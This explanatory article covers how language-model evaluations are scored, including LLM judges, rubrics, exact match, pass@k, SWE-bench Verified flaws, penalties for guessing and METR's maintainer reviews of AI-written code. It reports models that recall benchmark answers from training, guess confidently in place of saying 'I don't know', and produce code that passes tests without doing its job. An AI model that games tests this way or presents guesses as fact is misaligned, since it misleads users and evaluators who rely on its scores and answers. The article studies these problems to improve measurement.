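# Correctness benchmarks, multi-criteria evaluation and discovered criteria for language models

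## What an evaluation of a language model consists of

A language model is a program that takes in text and generates text in reply. The same model may answer exam questions, summarise contracts, write code and draft advertisements, and it does some of these jobs much better than others. An evaluation measures how well it does one of them. Evaluators give the model a set of tasks, collect what it writes and score the results. A benchmark is an evaluation with fixed tasks and a fixed scoring rule, so that other people can run the same test on other models.

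Developers compare models by their benchmark scores, and researchers use the same scores to decide what to improve next. Most benchmarks score only whether the answer is correct. Some score several qualities that their designers chose in advance, such as accuracy, speed and freedom from bias. In a smaller body of work, researchers start with the task and study its outputs, or the people who use them, to work out which qualities to score. How many qualities to score and when to choose them are separate questions.

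### From an item to a score

Suppose an online shop uses a language model to write product descriptions from customer reviews and wants to know whether the descriptions are good.

The shop starts with items. An item is a single task for the model, often with a reference answer. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind Stanford's HELM framework, gives an anatomy question as an example. The question is which term describes the body's ability to maintain its normal state, and of the four possible answers, "homeostasis" is marked as correct. One of the shop's items is about a camping lantern and contains a product sheet (210 grams, 12 hours of light, USB charging) and three reviews. One customer got through a whole weekend on a single charge, another snapped the hook on the second night, and a father reports that his daughter is no longer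 afraid of the dark. No single description of the lantern is the right one, so the product sheet is the only reference. A scenario is a list of such items that represents one use of the model.

The next part is the prompt, the text that presents the item to the model. The shop's prompt asks for a description of at most 300 words that leaves out the product's weaknesses and ends by inviting the reader to buy. A prompt's wording and layout can change the score a lot, so a score describes the model and the prompt together. Liang's team gave OPT, a model from Meta, a multiple-choice test of common sense in two formats. It scored 79.1% when each possible answer was in a separate prompt, but 30.2%, close to guessing, when all the answers were listed together as in an ordinary exam.

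The model then produces its output:

> Your children will never fear the dark again. This 210-gram lantern slips into any pack and shines for 12 hours on one USB charge. The hook can snap, so hang it with care. Order yours before the next trip.

To score this text, the shop needs at least one criterion, a quality to judge it by, such as brevity or factual correctness. It also needs a metric for each criterion, a procedure that turns the quality into a number. A metric for brevity might count words. The distinction matters because one criterion can have many metrics, and people who agree that descriptions should be "fair" or "clear" may disagree about how to measure that.

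The last part of an evaluation is a rule for combining scores across items, typically by averaging. NIST, the US standards institute, observes that evaluators often report a single accuracy figure, the proportion of correct outputs across a benchmark's items. This figure can describe how the model did on these particular items or estimate how it would do on the larger population of similar ones. If there are several criteria, the rule may also have to combine scores across them, and then somebody must decide how much each criterion counts.

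Evaluation software follows much the same order. In *AuditKIT* (2026), a toolkit for testing and comparing models, a dataset supplies the items, an adapter turns them into prompts, the model responds and metrics produce the scores. An optional step before the metrics extracts the part of the response to be scored. In the lantern example, this step would extract "12 hours" from the response before the comparison with the sheet.

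### Who does the grading

Some metrics can be computed with one line of code. The most common is exact match, which gives credit only when an answer is identical to the reference. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 81.3% used exact match for at least part of their scoring.

Code cannot easily check whether a description promises too much, and having a person check is slow and costs money. A cheaper substitute is an LLM judge, a language model that evaluators prompt to grade another model's outputs. Bean's team reviewed benchmarks published by 2024 and found that 17.1% used an LLM judge. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists a number, a label, a ranking, a preference and a written explanation among the outputs a judge may return.

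 Its verdict, in short, can be a score or a piece of prose.

The judge's input is fairly standard. The prompts in *JudgeMoE* (2026) contain a role, a criterion, the source material, the text to score, sometimes a reference, and an instruction to return a number in a set range. The shop might tell its judge to act as a careful copy editor, state the criterion, paste in the product sheet, the reviews and the description, and ask for a 0 or a 1.

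Often the instructions include a rubric, a written list of criteria against which the judge grades an output. Some authors define the term more narrowly. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, reserves it for a framework that domain experts help to write, with explicit requirements for each scoring level. In much of the research literature, a plain list of yes-or-no checks also counts as a rubric.

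A judge can be more reliable on some criteria than on others. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested Google's Gemini-3-Flash as a judge on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations with known labels. On factual accuracy, a yes-or-no question, the judge agreed with the label 87% of the time. On four graded qualities, including helpfulness and naturalness, it matched the exact grade only 38% to 58% of the time, though it was usually within one step. It also identified only 14% of the responses labelled too long. These results cover one judge on a small synthetic dataset, but they are a good reason to compare any judge with human grades before relying on it, and to check word limits with a word counter instead.

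### One description, three score sheets

The shop could grade the lantern text in three ways.

It could check correctness alone. The weight, the running time and the charging method all match the sheet, so the description gets full marks.

The evaluation could use a list of qualities chosen before anyone sees an output: the facts are right, the text stays under 300 words, it invites the reader to buy, and it repeats no complaint from the reviews. The description then loses marks for the sentence about the hook. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) used a closely similar list in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo write descriptions of 100 Amazon products from their details and reviews, and set four criteria: no negative reviews, no links, correct formatting and a word limit. An LLM judge checked the first, and code could check the rest. Two of the researchers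 also graded every description by hand and found only 51% of them good. Bad reviews and excessive length were common faults.

The shop could instead ask an editor to read forty descriptions first. Suppose she notices that the model keeps turning one customer's remark into a promise to everyone. For example, one father wrote that his daughter had stopped fearing the dark, and the description guarantees this for all children. Nobody had expected this error, so it wasn't on the list, and she adds it as a penalty.

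Rao and Callison-Burch give a simple formula for combining such verdicts. Add up the weights of the criteria that the text meets, subtract the weights of any penalties it triggers, and divide by the total of the positive weights, with the result limited to the range from 0 to 1. With invented weights, the three score sheets look like this:

| Check (weight) | Correctness only | Fixed list | List after reading outputs |
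|---|---|---|---|
| Facts match the sheet (3) | met | met | met |
| At most 300 words (1) | not scored | met | met |
| Invites the reader to buy (1) | not scored | met | met |
| Repeats no complaint (2) | not scored | not met | not met |
| Turns one remark into a promise (−2) | not scored | not scored | triggered |
| Combined score | 3/3 = 1.00 | 5/7 = 0.71 | 3/7 = 0.43 |

The text is the same in every column. The drop from 1.00 to 0.43 comes entirely from which criteria the shop chose and how much weight it gave them. If the editor had set her penalty at −1, the last figure would be 0.57.

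### How many criteria, and when to choose them

The lantern's score sheets differ in length and origin. The shop settled the correctness check and the longer fixed list in advance. The editor's list is longer still and came about differently.

Criteria are predefined if evaluators fixed them before anyone looked at the outputs to be judged. They are discovered if someone derived them from the particular task, its users, its experts or the outputs. An evaluation can use one criterion or several of either kind, which gives four combinations.

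GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, has one predefined criterion, an exact match between the model's answer and the reference. HELM has seven predefined criteria, accuracy and six other qualities. A user study by Shankar's team is the clearest case of an evaluation with several discovered criteria. Nine practitioners graded a model's attempts to pick out well-known names from tweets, and five wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of bad output they hadn't foreseen. The team called such changes criteria drift.

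A single discovered criterion is harder to find in practice, and the nearest example is a proposal. A Canadian court held Air Canada liable for a nonexistent bereavement discount that its chatbot had promised a customer. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a developer could test for that kind of failure by having a language model play difficult customers and then checking the chatbot's replies against the company's policy.

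| | Predefined | Discovered |
|---|---|---|
| One criterion | GSM8K: does the answer match? | Proposal only: does the airline chatbot keep to company policy? |
| Several criteria | HELM: accuracy and six other qualities | User study by Shankar and colleagues: practitioners revise their list as they grade |

Keeping the rows separate from the columns helps diagnose what is wrong with an evaluation. If the shop had added tone, grammar and formatting to its fixed list, it would have had more numbers but still missed the false promise, which it would have caught with the editor's one criterion alone.

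The distinction between the table's columns is less firm than it looks. Once the editor stops changing her list and applies it to next month's model, the list is predefined for that model's outputs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also accepts that evaluators may need to refine a rubric for open-ended tasks after seeing early outputs, and asks them to document every change. It asks them to use the same criteria and graders for every model in a comparison, so if the list changes partway through, they must grade the earlier outputs again.

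### Two meanings of "holistic"

The H in HELM stands for "holistic". For Liang's team, a holistic evaluation covers many scenarios, measures many qualities in each, tests all models under the same conditions and includes a statement of what it leaves out. HELM reports the results for each quality separately, so a reader can see where a model is accurate but slow, or accurate but biased.

In education, "holistic" means nearly the opposite of what it means in HELM's name. A teacher grades an essay holistically by giving it one overall mark, and analytically by giving separate marks for argument, evidence and grammar. Researchers on LLM judges have largely adopted this usage. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) classes the chatbot test MT-Bench as holistic because it yields one overall judgement. It classes G-Eval, which scores separate dimensions,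 as analytic, and HealthBench, which breaks quality down into yes-or-no checks, as "atomic". By these definitions, HELM is an analytic evaluation.

"Holistic" also has a third usage. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a "holistic" judge reads the whole rubric at once but returns a separate verdict on each criterion. The paper's main runs instead show the judge one criterion at a time to avoid the halo effect, in which a good impression on one quality raises the marks for others. For example, a judge that likes a response's opening line might mark its factual accuracy too leniently.

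An overall grade doesn't fit neatly into the two-by-two table, because the grader may weigh several qualities but report only one number. Whether using a single number is a weakness depends on the purpose. Rao and Callison-Burch prefer separate scores, partly because these show which criteria a judge handles unreliably and which faults a developer should fix. However, *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) cites several studies in which LLM judges agreed better with human raters when they made a single overall judgement. Both can be true, since a judge may agree with people on whether an essay is a B but explain the grade poorly.

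### Constructs and construct validity

The shop can count the words in a description, but it cannot directly measure how good the description is. Quality is an example of what social scientists call a construct, a theoretical quantity that cannot be measured directly the way a person's height can. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) draws this contrast and treats a model's capabilities, such as mathematical reasoning, as constructs. Evaluators can only measure something else and argue that it stands in for the construct.

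Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept it is said to measure. Saxon's team give the example of an exam on which a diligent student and the answer key both score 100%, although the answer key doesn't understand the subject. Subtler gaps between a score and the concept are more common. Bean's team point out that exams which forbid calculators use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on such questions is weak evidence of how it would handle larger numbers, even if the benchmark has "mathematics" in its name.

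Benchmark designers often don't argue that their benchmark measures what they intend it to measure. In the review by Bean's team, 78.2% of the articles defined what they set out to measure, and nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to.

Validity depends on the claim being made as well as on the test. The lantern description's full marks for correctness are good evidence that the model copies specifications accurately, but poor evidence that it writes good product descriptions. The longer lists help only if a good description has to meet the criteria on them. However, the International Network's guide warns that automating grading favours whatever a machine can score easily. For example, a machine can check a word limit far more easily than it can detect a false promise.

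## How scoring by correct answers works and why it dominates

The simplest scoring rule compares a model's answer with one written in advance. Multiple-choice tests limit the possible answers to a short list, and coding tests run the model's program to see whether it works. Each answer is scored as right or wrong.

### Exact match

Nathan Lambert's lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* includes a school arithmetic problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. How many apples does it have now? The reference answer is 9.

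Suppose the model writes that 3 apples were left after lunch, so with 6 more there are 9. The scoring software finds the final answer, removes stray spaces and punctuation, and compares what remains with the reference answer. The model gets one point if the two are identical and zero otherwise.

The difficult part is finding the answer in the response. Software that takes the first number would pick 3, and a model that writes "nine" gets no credit unless the software converts words into digits. Evaluators therefore often tell the model how to end its response. Lambert warns that a formatting mismatch can lower a model's score from 60% to nearly zero, and notes that some evaluators now use an LLM judge just to locate the answer.

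### Multiple choice

Another of Lambert's examples is a multiple-choice question on the chemical symbol for sodium, with the options Na, S, N and Ca. The evaluator can let the model write a response, extract the letter it chose and score that letter by exact match.

The evaluator can instead read the answer from the model's probabilities, without having the model write anything. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so the evaluator can show it the question and the four options and compare the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D". The letter with the highest probability counts as the model's answer. The evaluator can also leave out the list of options and compare how probable each full answer is as a continuation of the question.

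Scoring full answers by their probability can favor strings that are likely whatever the question. One correction divides each answer's probability after the question by its probability without the question. In an invented example, a model gives "S" a probability of 0.20 after the sodium question and "Na" 0.15. If their probabilities without the question are 0.10 and 0.01, the corrected values are 2 for "S" and 15 for "Na", so the model's answer changes from "S" to the correct "Na".

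Probability scoring suited early models, which were trained only to continue text and often couldn't produce a clean answer. According to Lambert, scoring generated answers has been standard since about 2024 for models further trained to follow instructions. It is also closer to how people use a model.

### Unit tests

Evaluators check code by running it rather than comparing it with a reference solution, which works badly because many different programs can do the same job. A unit test is a short program that calls another program with a known input and checks the result.

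SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 bug reports from real software projects. In one of them, the username check in Django, a toolkit for building websites, accepted names that ended in a line break. The correct fix changes the end of one search pattern. One test could submit "maria" followed by a line break and require the check to reject it. A second test could confirm that the check still accepts plain "maria".

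The benchmark uses two sets of tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that one set fails on the original code and should pass after the repair, while the other passes beforehand and should still pass afterwards. The model sees the bug report and the code but not the tests, and it gets credit only if every test passes.

Evaluators sometimes give a model several attempts and report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. To estimate it, they collect a larger number of attempts, n, and count those that pass, c. For each problem they then calculate

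pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that all k attempts fail. If 3 of 10 attempts pass, pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@5 is 0.92. The benchmark's score is the average over its problems, so a coding score means little unless the evaluator also states how many attempts it allows.

### How common it is

The best count comes from the review by Bean and colleagues, who started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published up to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out unsuitable papers, leaving 522. Then 29 experts checked those by hand and kept 445. The experts recorded how each benchmark defined its subject, chose its items and scored the answers.

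| Scoring method | Used for at least part of the scoring | Only method used |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 81.3% | 40.7% |
| Partial credit against a correct answer | 20.9% | 0.9% |
| LLM judge | 17.1% | 3.1% |
| Human ratings | 13.0% | 1.8% |

The right-hand column shows that two in five benchmarks relied on exact match alone, while very few used only an LLM judge or only human raters. The figures are approximate because reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that two of them coded. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

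Most of the papers defined the concept they set out to measure, but only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This is a serious omission because the same model can score differently from one run to the next. Lambert reports a typical spread across repeated runs of 14 models of 0.22 percentage points on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, and 1.48 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Lambert's rule of thumb is to treat a one-point difference between the scores two companies announce as noise.

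AI researchers often relied on a single measure before today's chatbots existed. In *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence*, Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues (2020) examined 2,298 benchmark datasets from across AI, including image recognition. They found that 77.2% of the datasets had results for only one metric. Accuracy was the most common metric, used by 38% of the datasets. It already had a well-known weakness, which is that a program can score 95% by always naming the same category if 95% of the items belong to it.

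For generated text, the usual measure was similarity to a reference. In *A global analysis of metrics used for measuring performance*, Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues (2022) looked at 491 language datasets and found that 61.1% used BLEU, which counts how many short runs of words in an output also occur in a reference translation. Only 6.7% used exact match. The analysis excluded metrics that aren't specific to language, such as accuracy, so the 6.7% can't be compared directly with the 81.3% in the later review.

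Correctness scoring doesn't dominate research on open-ended text generation. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues studied 3,334 papers in this area for *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026), excluding tasks that can be checked against exact answers or by running code. LLM judges appeared in less than 1% of these papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025, when they overtook human evaluation (43%). But about 95% of the papers still used automatic metrics, and BLEU remained among the most common.

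### Why benchmark designers choose it

The most obvious reason is that grading costs little. Once an answer key exists, a computer can check thousands of short answers in seconds. Writing the key may be expensive, but it has to be done only once. AI researcher Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a competition maths problem, which takes real work to check from scratch but almost none if the answer is known. Good test cases make code easier to check in the same way. The savings apply only to grading, though. Lambert estimates that thoroughly running a modern set of tests for agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) costs more than $100,000.

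An answer key also makes grading reproducible. Another lab can apply the same key to the same outputs and get the same score, which is hard to guarantee with human graders or with an LLM judge that its developer may update.

Scoring by correct answers also leaves less to argue about. Two editors may disagree about whether a product description is engaging, but not about whether the cafeteria has 9 apples. Wei considers this essential, and warns in *Successful language model evals* that researchers quickly abandon a benchmark if they look up why their model lost a mark and disagree with the grading. Wei stopped using Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, once GPT-4's apparent errors were more likely to be mistakes in the answer key.

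Correctness scoring naturally produces the single number that a leaderboard needs. Wei can't think of a great benchmark without a single-number metric, and thought the first version of HELM had "way too many metrics and subsets". A single number also makes a result easy to announce. Most of Wei's examples of successful benchmarks became well known when an important paper used them to show a breakthrough. For example, researchers used GSM8K to show that models solve more math problems when they write out their reasoning.

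Scoring by correct answers dominates partly because the field inherited it from an older practice in language technology. Saxon and colleagues describe this practice, the common task framework, in which rival systems compete in public on the same training and test data. It worked well for speech recognition and machine translation, where the job was concrete and narrow. Researchers later used the same kind of contest to support claims about general abilities such as reasoning. Saxon and colleagues also blame incentives. A carefully designed benchmark is much harder to build than a well-publicised one that models will soon master, but in the short term it earns its makers no more recognition.

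The newest reason is that developers can also use checkable answers to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program rewards the successful attempts, and training makes similar attempts more likely. The answer key for the apple problem can supply the reward without any changes, so a company that builds a checker for either evaluation or training can use it for the other with little extra work. Lambert points to an online hub with more than 2,500 checkable environments that developers can use for both.

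Wei turns this into a "verifier's law": the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. The best tasks have solutions that everyone agrees on, that a computer can check in seconds and in large numbers, and whose scores closely track their quality. It also helps if solutions can be ranked from better to worse. Wei says that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet every condition except the ranking, and that averaging right-or-wrong results over many items makes up for that.

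As evidence for the law, Wei notes that most benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has since solved them. But Wei also says that hard-to-verify benchmarks struggle to become popular. This weakens the evidence, because it leaves few well-known failures to compare with the successes.

### The case for scoring correctness

Besides being convenient, correctness scoring tests a quality that many jobs require before any other matters. If a camping lantern runs for 6 hours, a charming description that gives the figure as 12 is worse than a dull one that gets it right. The same is true of a drug dose, a tax calculation or code that has to run.

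A correctness score is also hard to dispute. Nobody can disprove a developer's claim that a model's essays are insightful, but anyone can check that 8 is the wrong answer to the problem about the cafeteria's apples.

Extra criteria also bring extra measurement errors. The LLM judge that Rao and Callison-Burch tested was much less reliable on qualities such as helpfulness than on yes-or-no factual checks. Reporting an unreliable score next to a reliable one doesn't necessarily tell anyone more about the model. Wei has a similar worry about websites where people vote for the better of two responses, because they produce a single number and it isn't clear how much style counts in it compared with correctness.

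In an account of successful benchmarks, Wei argues that teams decide what to improve by looking at benchmarks, so a simple test that they trust and run every day is more useful than a richer one they ignore. Wei therefore recommends that a benchmark have at least 1,000 items, because scores on smaller ones jump around between versions of a model during training. It should also test something central to intelligence, be easy to run, contain few mistakes and stay difficult for long enough to be useful. BIG-Bench, a very large collection of tasks, is one of Wei's favourites and provided plenty of information, but it never caught on because researchers found it inconvenient to run.

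This is a strong case for using correctness scores to guide model development, but a weaker one for using them to choose a model for a particular job. Wei counts a benchmark as successful if breakthrough papers use it and researchers trust it, which measures adoption. A popular benchmark can still measure the wrong thing, and Wei accepts that no single benchmark adequately evaluates language models.

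### The choices behind a correctness score

Correctness scores also depend on decisions unrelated to the right answer. In HellaSwag, a common-sense test, a model chooses which of several endings best continues a short text. OPT scored 79.1% when the probability of each ending was calculated separately and then compared, and 30.2% in another format. Correcting the separate probabilities for how likely each ending was on its own lowered the higher score to 54.8%, with the same model, questions and answer key.

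The format can also change which model scores higher. With the corrected probabilities, OPT scored 58.6% on OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test, and a model from Anthropic scored 55.8%. When the prompt listed the options together, OPT fell to 30.9% and Anthropic's model rose to 69.6%. Using the same format for every model therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

Those models are old, but evaluators of newer ones face similar choices. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) finds that the formatting of answer options affects scores on questions about images. Agents' scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. Lambert cites a test environment in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with a hand-crafted one. On Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, giving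 GPT-5.2 three to five times as long raised its score by 6 to 15 points.

The answer key itself can be wrong. SWE-bench Verified was intended as a clean benchmark. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems from an earlier version, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, helped choose the best 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

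The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. One problem was to change a tool that draws diagrams of code so that it used type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data it expects. The tests tried to load a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail.

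In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description hadn't asked for. For example, the original programmers had fixed three bugs in a mathematics library at once. The description mentioned only one of them, but the tests covered all three.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that were difficult for o3, not to the whole benchmark. It represents about 82 problems, so at least about 16% of the 500 have errors. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that runs the test independently, gives an earlier estimate of 5–10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

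Vals AI, another testing company, listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% on its *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard on September 1, 2026. Scores should level off at around 84% if 16% of the problems are close to impossible to pass from their descriptions. Better models may be guessing more of the unstated requirements from the surrounding code, and they may also remember the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, which is evidence that they had seen them in training. While working on one Django problem, GPT-5.2 recalled an unstated parameter that the tests required and roughly which version of Django had introduced it.

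OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It later audited 731 Pro tasks in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. This time the tests clearly erred in both directions, with some rejecting correct solutions and others checking so little that an incomplete fix could pass.

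## What a correctness score leaves out

Benchmarks like SWE-bench Verified would have gaps even if their answer keys had no errors. Most correctness scores give a wrong answer and an honest "I don't know" the same zero. A coding score usually ignores whether a working program is slow or hard to maintain. A medical exam score doesn't show whether a worried person can get the right advice from the model. Evaluators can fill some of these gaps by defining the task more broadly and still scoring correctness, but others require a separate criterion.

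### Why guessing pays

On most benchmarks a right answer earns 1 point and anything else, including abstention (declining to answer), earns 0. A model with probability p of being right earns p points on average by answering, so it scores better by answering than by abstaining whenever p is above zero. A blind guess among four options earns 0.25 points on average, and a random guess at someone's birthday earns about 1/365 of a point.

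Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this rule is one reason models still hallucinate, or present plausible falsehoods as fact. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Some of these errors begin in a model's initial training on large amounts of text, because the model can't infer an arbitrary fact, such as a birthday, that it has barely seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the team expects the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at that stage. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead. But developers judge that training largely by benchmarks, and nine of the ten popular ones the team examined graded answers strictly as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't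 know". The tenth, WildBench, uses an LLM to score answers from 1 to 10, but its rubric may still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair response that contains invented facts.

### What a wrong answer should cost

The proposed repair is to subtract points for wrong answers. To find out how many, first choose a confidence level t above which the model ought to answer. A model whose confidence is exactly t should gain nothing and lose nothing by answering. If x is the penalty, then

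t × 1 − (1 − t) × x = 0, which gives x = t / (1 − t)

With this penalty, a model that is right with probability p can expect to earn

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) = (p − t) / (1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so answering is better than abstaining exactly when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. The paper gives 2 points for the 75% threshold, which doesn't match its own formula. At a threshold of zero there is no penalty, and the score is ordinary accuracy.

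Suppose two models take the same 100-question test. Model A gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B gets 55 right and 5 wrong, and abstains on the other 40.

| Threshold t | Penalty per wrong answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 60 | 55 |
| 50% | 1 | 60 − 40 = 20 | 55 − 5 = 50 |
| 75% | 3 | 60 − 120 = −60 | 55 − 15 = 40 |
| 90% | 9 | 60 − 360 = −300 | 55 − 45 = 10 |

A leads B by 60 to 55 on accuracy, but B leads by 50 to 20 if each wrong answer loses one point. A has five more right answers than B and 35 more wrong ones, so B overtakes A once the penalty exceeds one seventh of a point, which corresponds to a threshold of 12.5%. Ranking these models by accuracy therefore suits only someone who wants an answer even when it is seven times as likely to be wrong as right.

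The table holds both models' answers fixed, but Kalai and colleagues want the benchmark's instructions to state the threshold and the penalty, so that a model can guess under one rule and abstain under another. If the rule is hidden, a developer has to trade extra right answers against extra errors without knowing how heavily errors are penalized, and no imperfect model is best under every penalty. Stating the rule could allow a single model to be best under all of them. Some school and university entrance exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have deducted marks for wrong answers in this way.

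They also want established benchmarks such as SWE-bench to adopt the rule. Separate hallucination tests already exist, but developers have little reason to care about them if the caution they reward lowers a model's score everywhere else. Accounting for "I don't know" answers is only a start. Ideally the penalty would reflect the harm an error does, which depends on the application, so any general threshold is somewhat arbitrary. The scheme also gives every error the same penalty, whether a date is one day off or a drug dose is ten times too high.

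Training also creates an incentive to guess. Reinforcement learning often rewards a model only for correct answers, and Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that this often damages calibration, the agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right. It can also lead to more wrong answers on other kinds of problems. They instead have the model state its confidence with each answer and subtract a Brier score from the reward, which is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A wrong answer given with 90% confidence lowers the reward by 0.81, while the same answer given with 20% confidence lowers it by 0.04. Training with this reward improved accuracy as well as calibration, which is one of the seven qualities HELM measures.

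These problems arise because the task is too narrow. It requires the model to answer every question, when most users would want it to answer the ones it knows and admit that it doesn't know the rest. Correctness can remain a criterion, with the same answer key and the same judgement of each answer as right or wrong.

### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures guessing with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Besides accuracy, it reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of a model's failures that are wrong answers rather than declined questions. Model A in the example has a rate of 100% because all 40 of its failures are wrong answers. Model B's rate is 11%, or 5 wrong answers out of 45 failures.

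In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 55%, both at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Astra guessed this often even though its accuracy on the same questions was second only to that of Claude Fable 5.2.

Google's models guess much less. In October, the Chinese news site Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026) reported rates of 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon. Carbon also took first place on AA-Omniscience that month, as Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) announced, so a model with a low rate can still know a lot. But while Carbon scored nine points higher than Argon on Artificial Analysis' overall index, its rate was nearly three times as high. Someone who looked only at the index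 would have missed the extra guessing.

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, not among all its answers. If a model with a 59% rate answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, it would get about 24 wrong. A model that never answered anything would have a perfect rate of 0%, so the rate is of little use without the accuracy score. In the October 2026 version of its index, Artificial Analysis (2026) counts accuracy on these questions for 10% of the total and the avoidance of hallucination for 5%. Combining accuracy and one minus the hallucination rate in that two-to-one ratio would give model A a score of 40 out of 100 and model B a score of 66.

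### Code that passes its tests

The tests in a coding benchmark check what a program does, but the people who maintain a software project also have to read the code, fix it and build on it for years. When a programmer proposes a change, known as a pull request, a maintainer reviews it and either merges it or asks for more work. METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do, has twice compared this kind of review with automated tests.

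METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. One task was to write a function that cuts out part of a text without splitting an emoji. The original programmers had needed 20 minutes to four hours per task. The agent's work passed all of the programmers' tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests by hand and judged none ready to merge.

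Four of the 15 had passed every test. None included adequate tests for its new code, which large projects require. Three had poor documentation, three broke formatting or typing rules, and two had other problems such as brittle or hard-to-read code. One passed the tests without doing its main job correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a test-passing change ready, about a third of the time the original programmer had spent on the whole task.

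Four test-passing changes is a very small sample, and METR's staff judged them, not the projects' maintainers. Both projects are mature and have strict standards, so a small company might have accepted some of the same code for an internal tool.

METR (2026) answered several of these doubts with a larger study. Four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 of the benchmark's problems, along with 47 of the original human solutions. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. The AI-written changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

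Maintainers disagree with one another, and these four accepted only 68% of the human solutions, all of which the projects had merged. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so an acceptance rate of 34% became an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Scores based on their decisions were on average 24 points lower than scores based on tests, or 35 points lower without the correction.

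METR also found that test scores rose about 10 points a year faster than the maintainers' acceptance rate, but this result is shaky. The difference shrank to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12, when METR included only models that were the best available when released.

The study could have erred in the other direction by treating every change that failed the tests as one a maintainer would reject. METR checked 31 such changes, covering 27 problems, and found that the tests had rejected a valid solution on only one problem. OpenAI's audit found far more tests that reject valid solutions, but it covered only problems that o3 had trouble solving.

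METR does not present the gap as a limit on what models can do. Each model had one attempt, without the comments and chance to revise that a human programmer gets. Better instructions might prevent many of the complaints about style. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and several generations have followed it.

The maintainers rejected changes for two kinds of reasons. Some changes were incorrect because they didn't solve the problem or broke something elsewhere in the project. A fuller set of tests could catch these. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Tests of behavior can't catch those faults, so the evaluation needs a second criterion.

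### Grading code as a maintainer would

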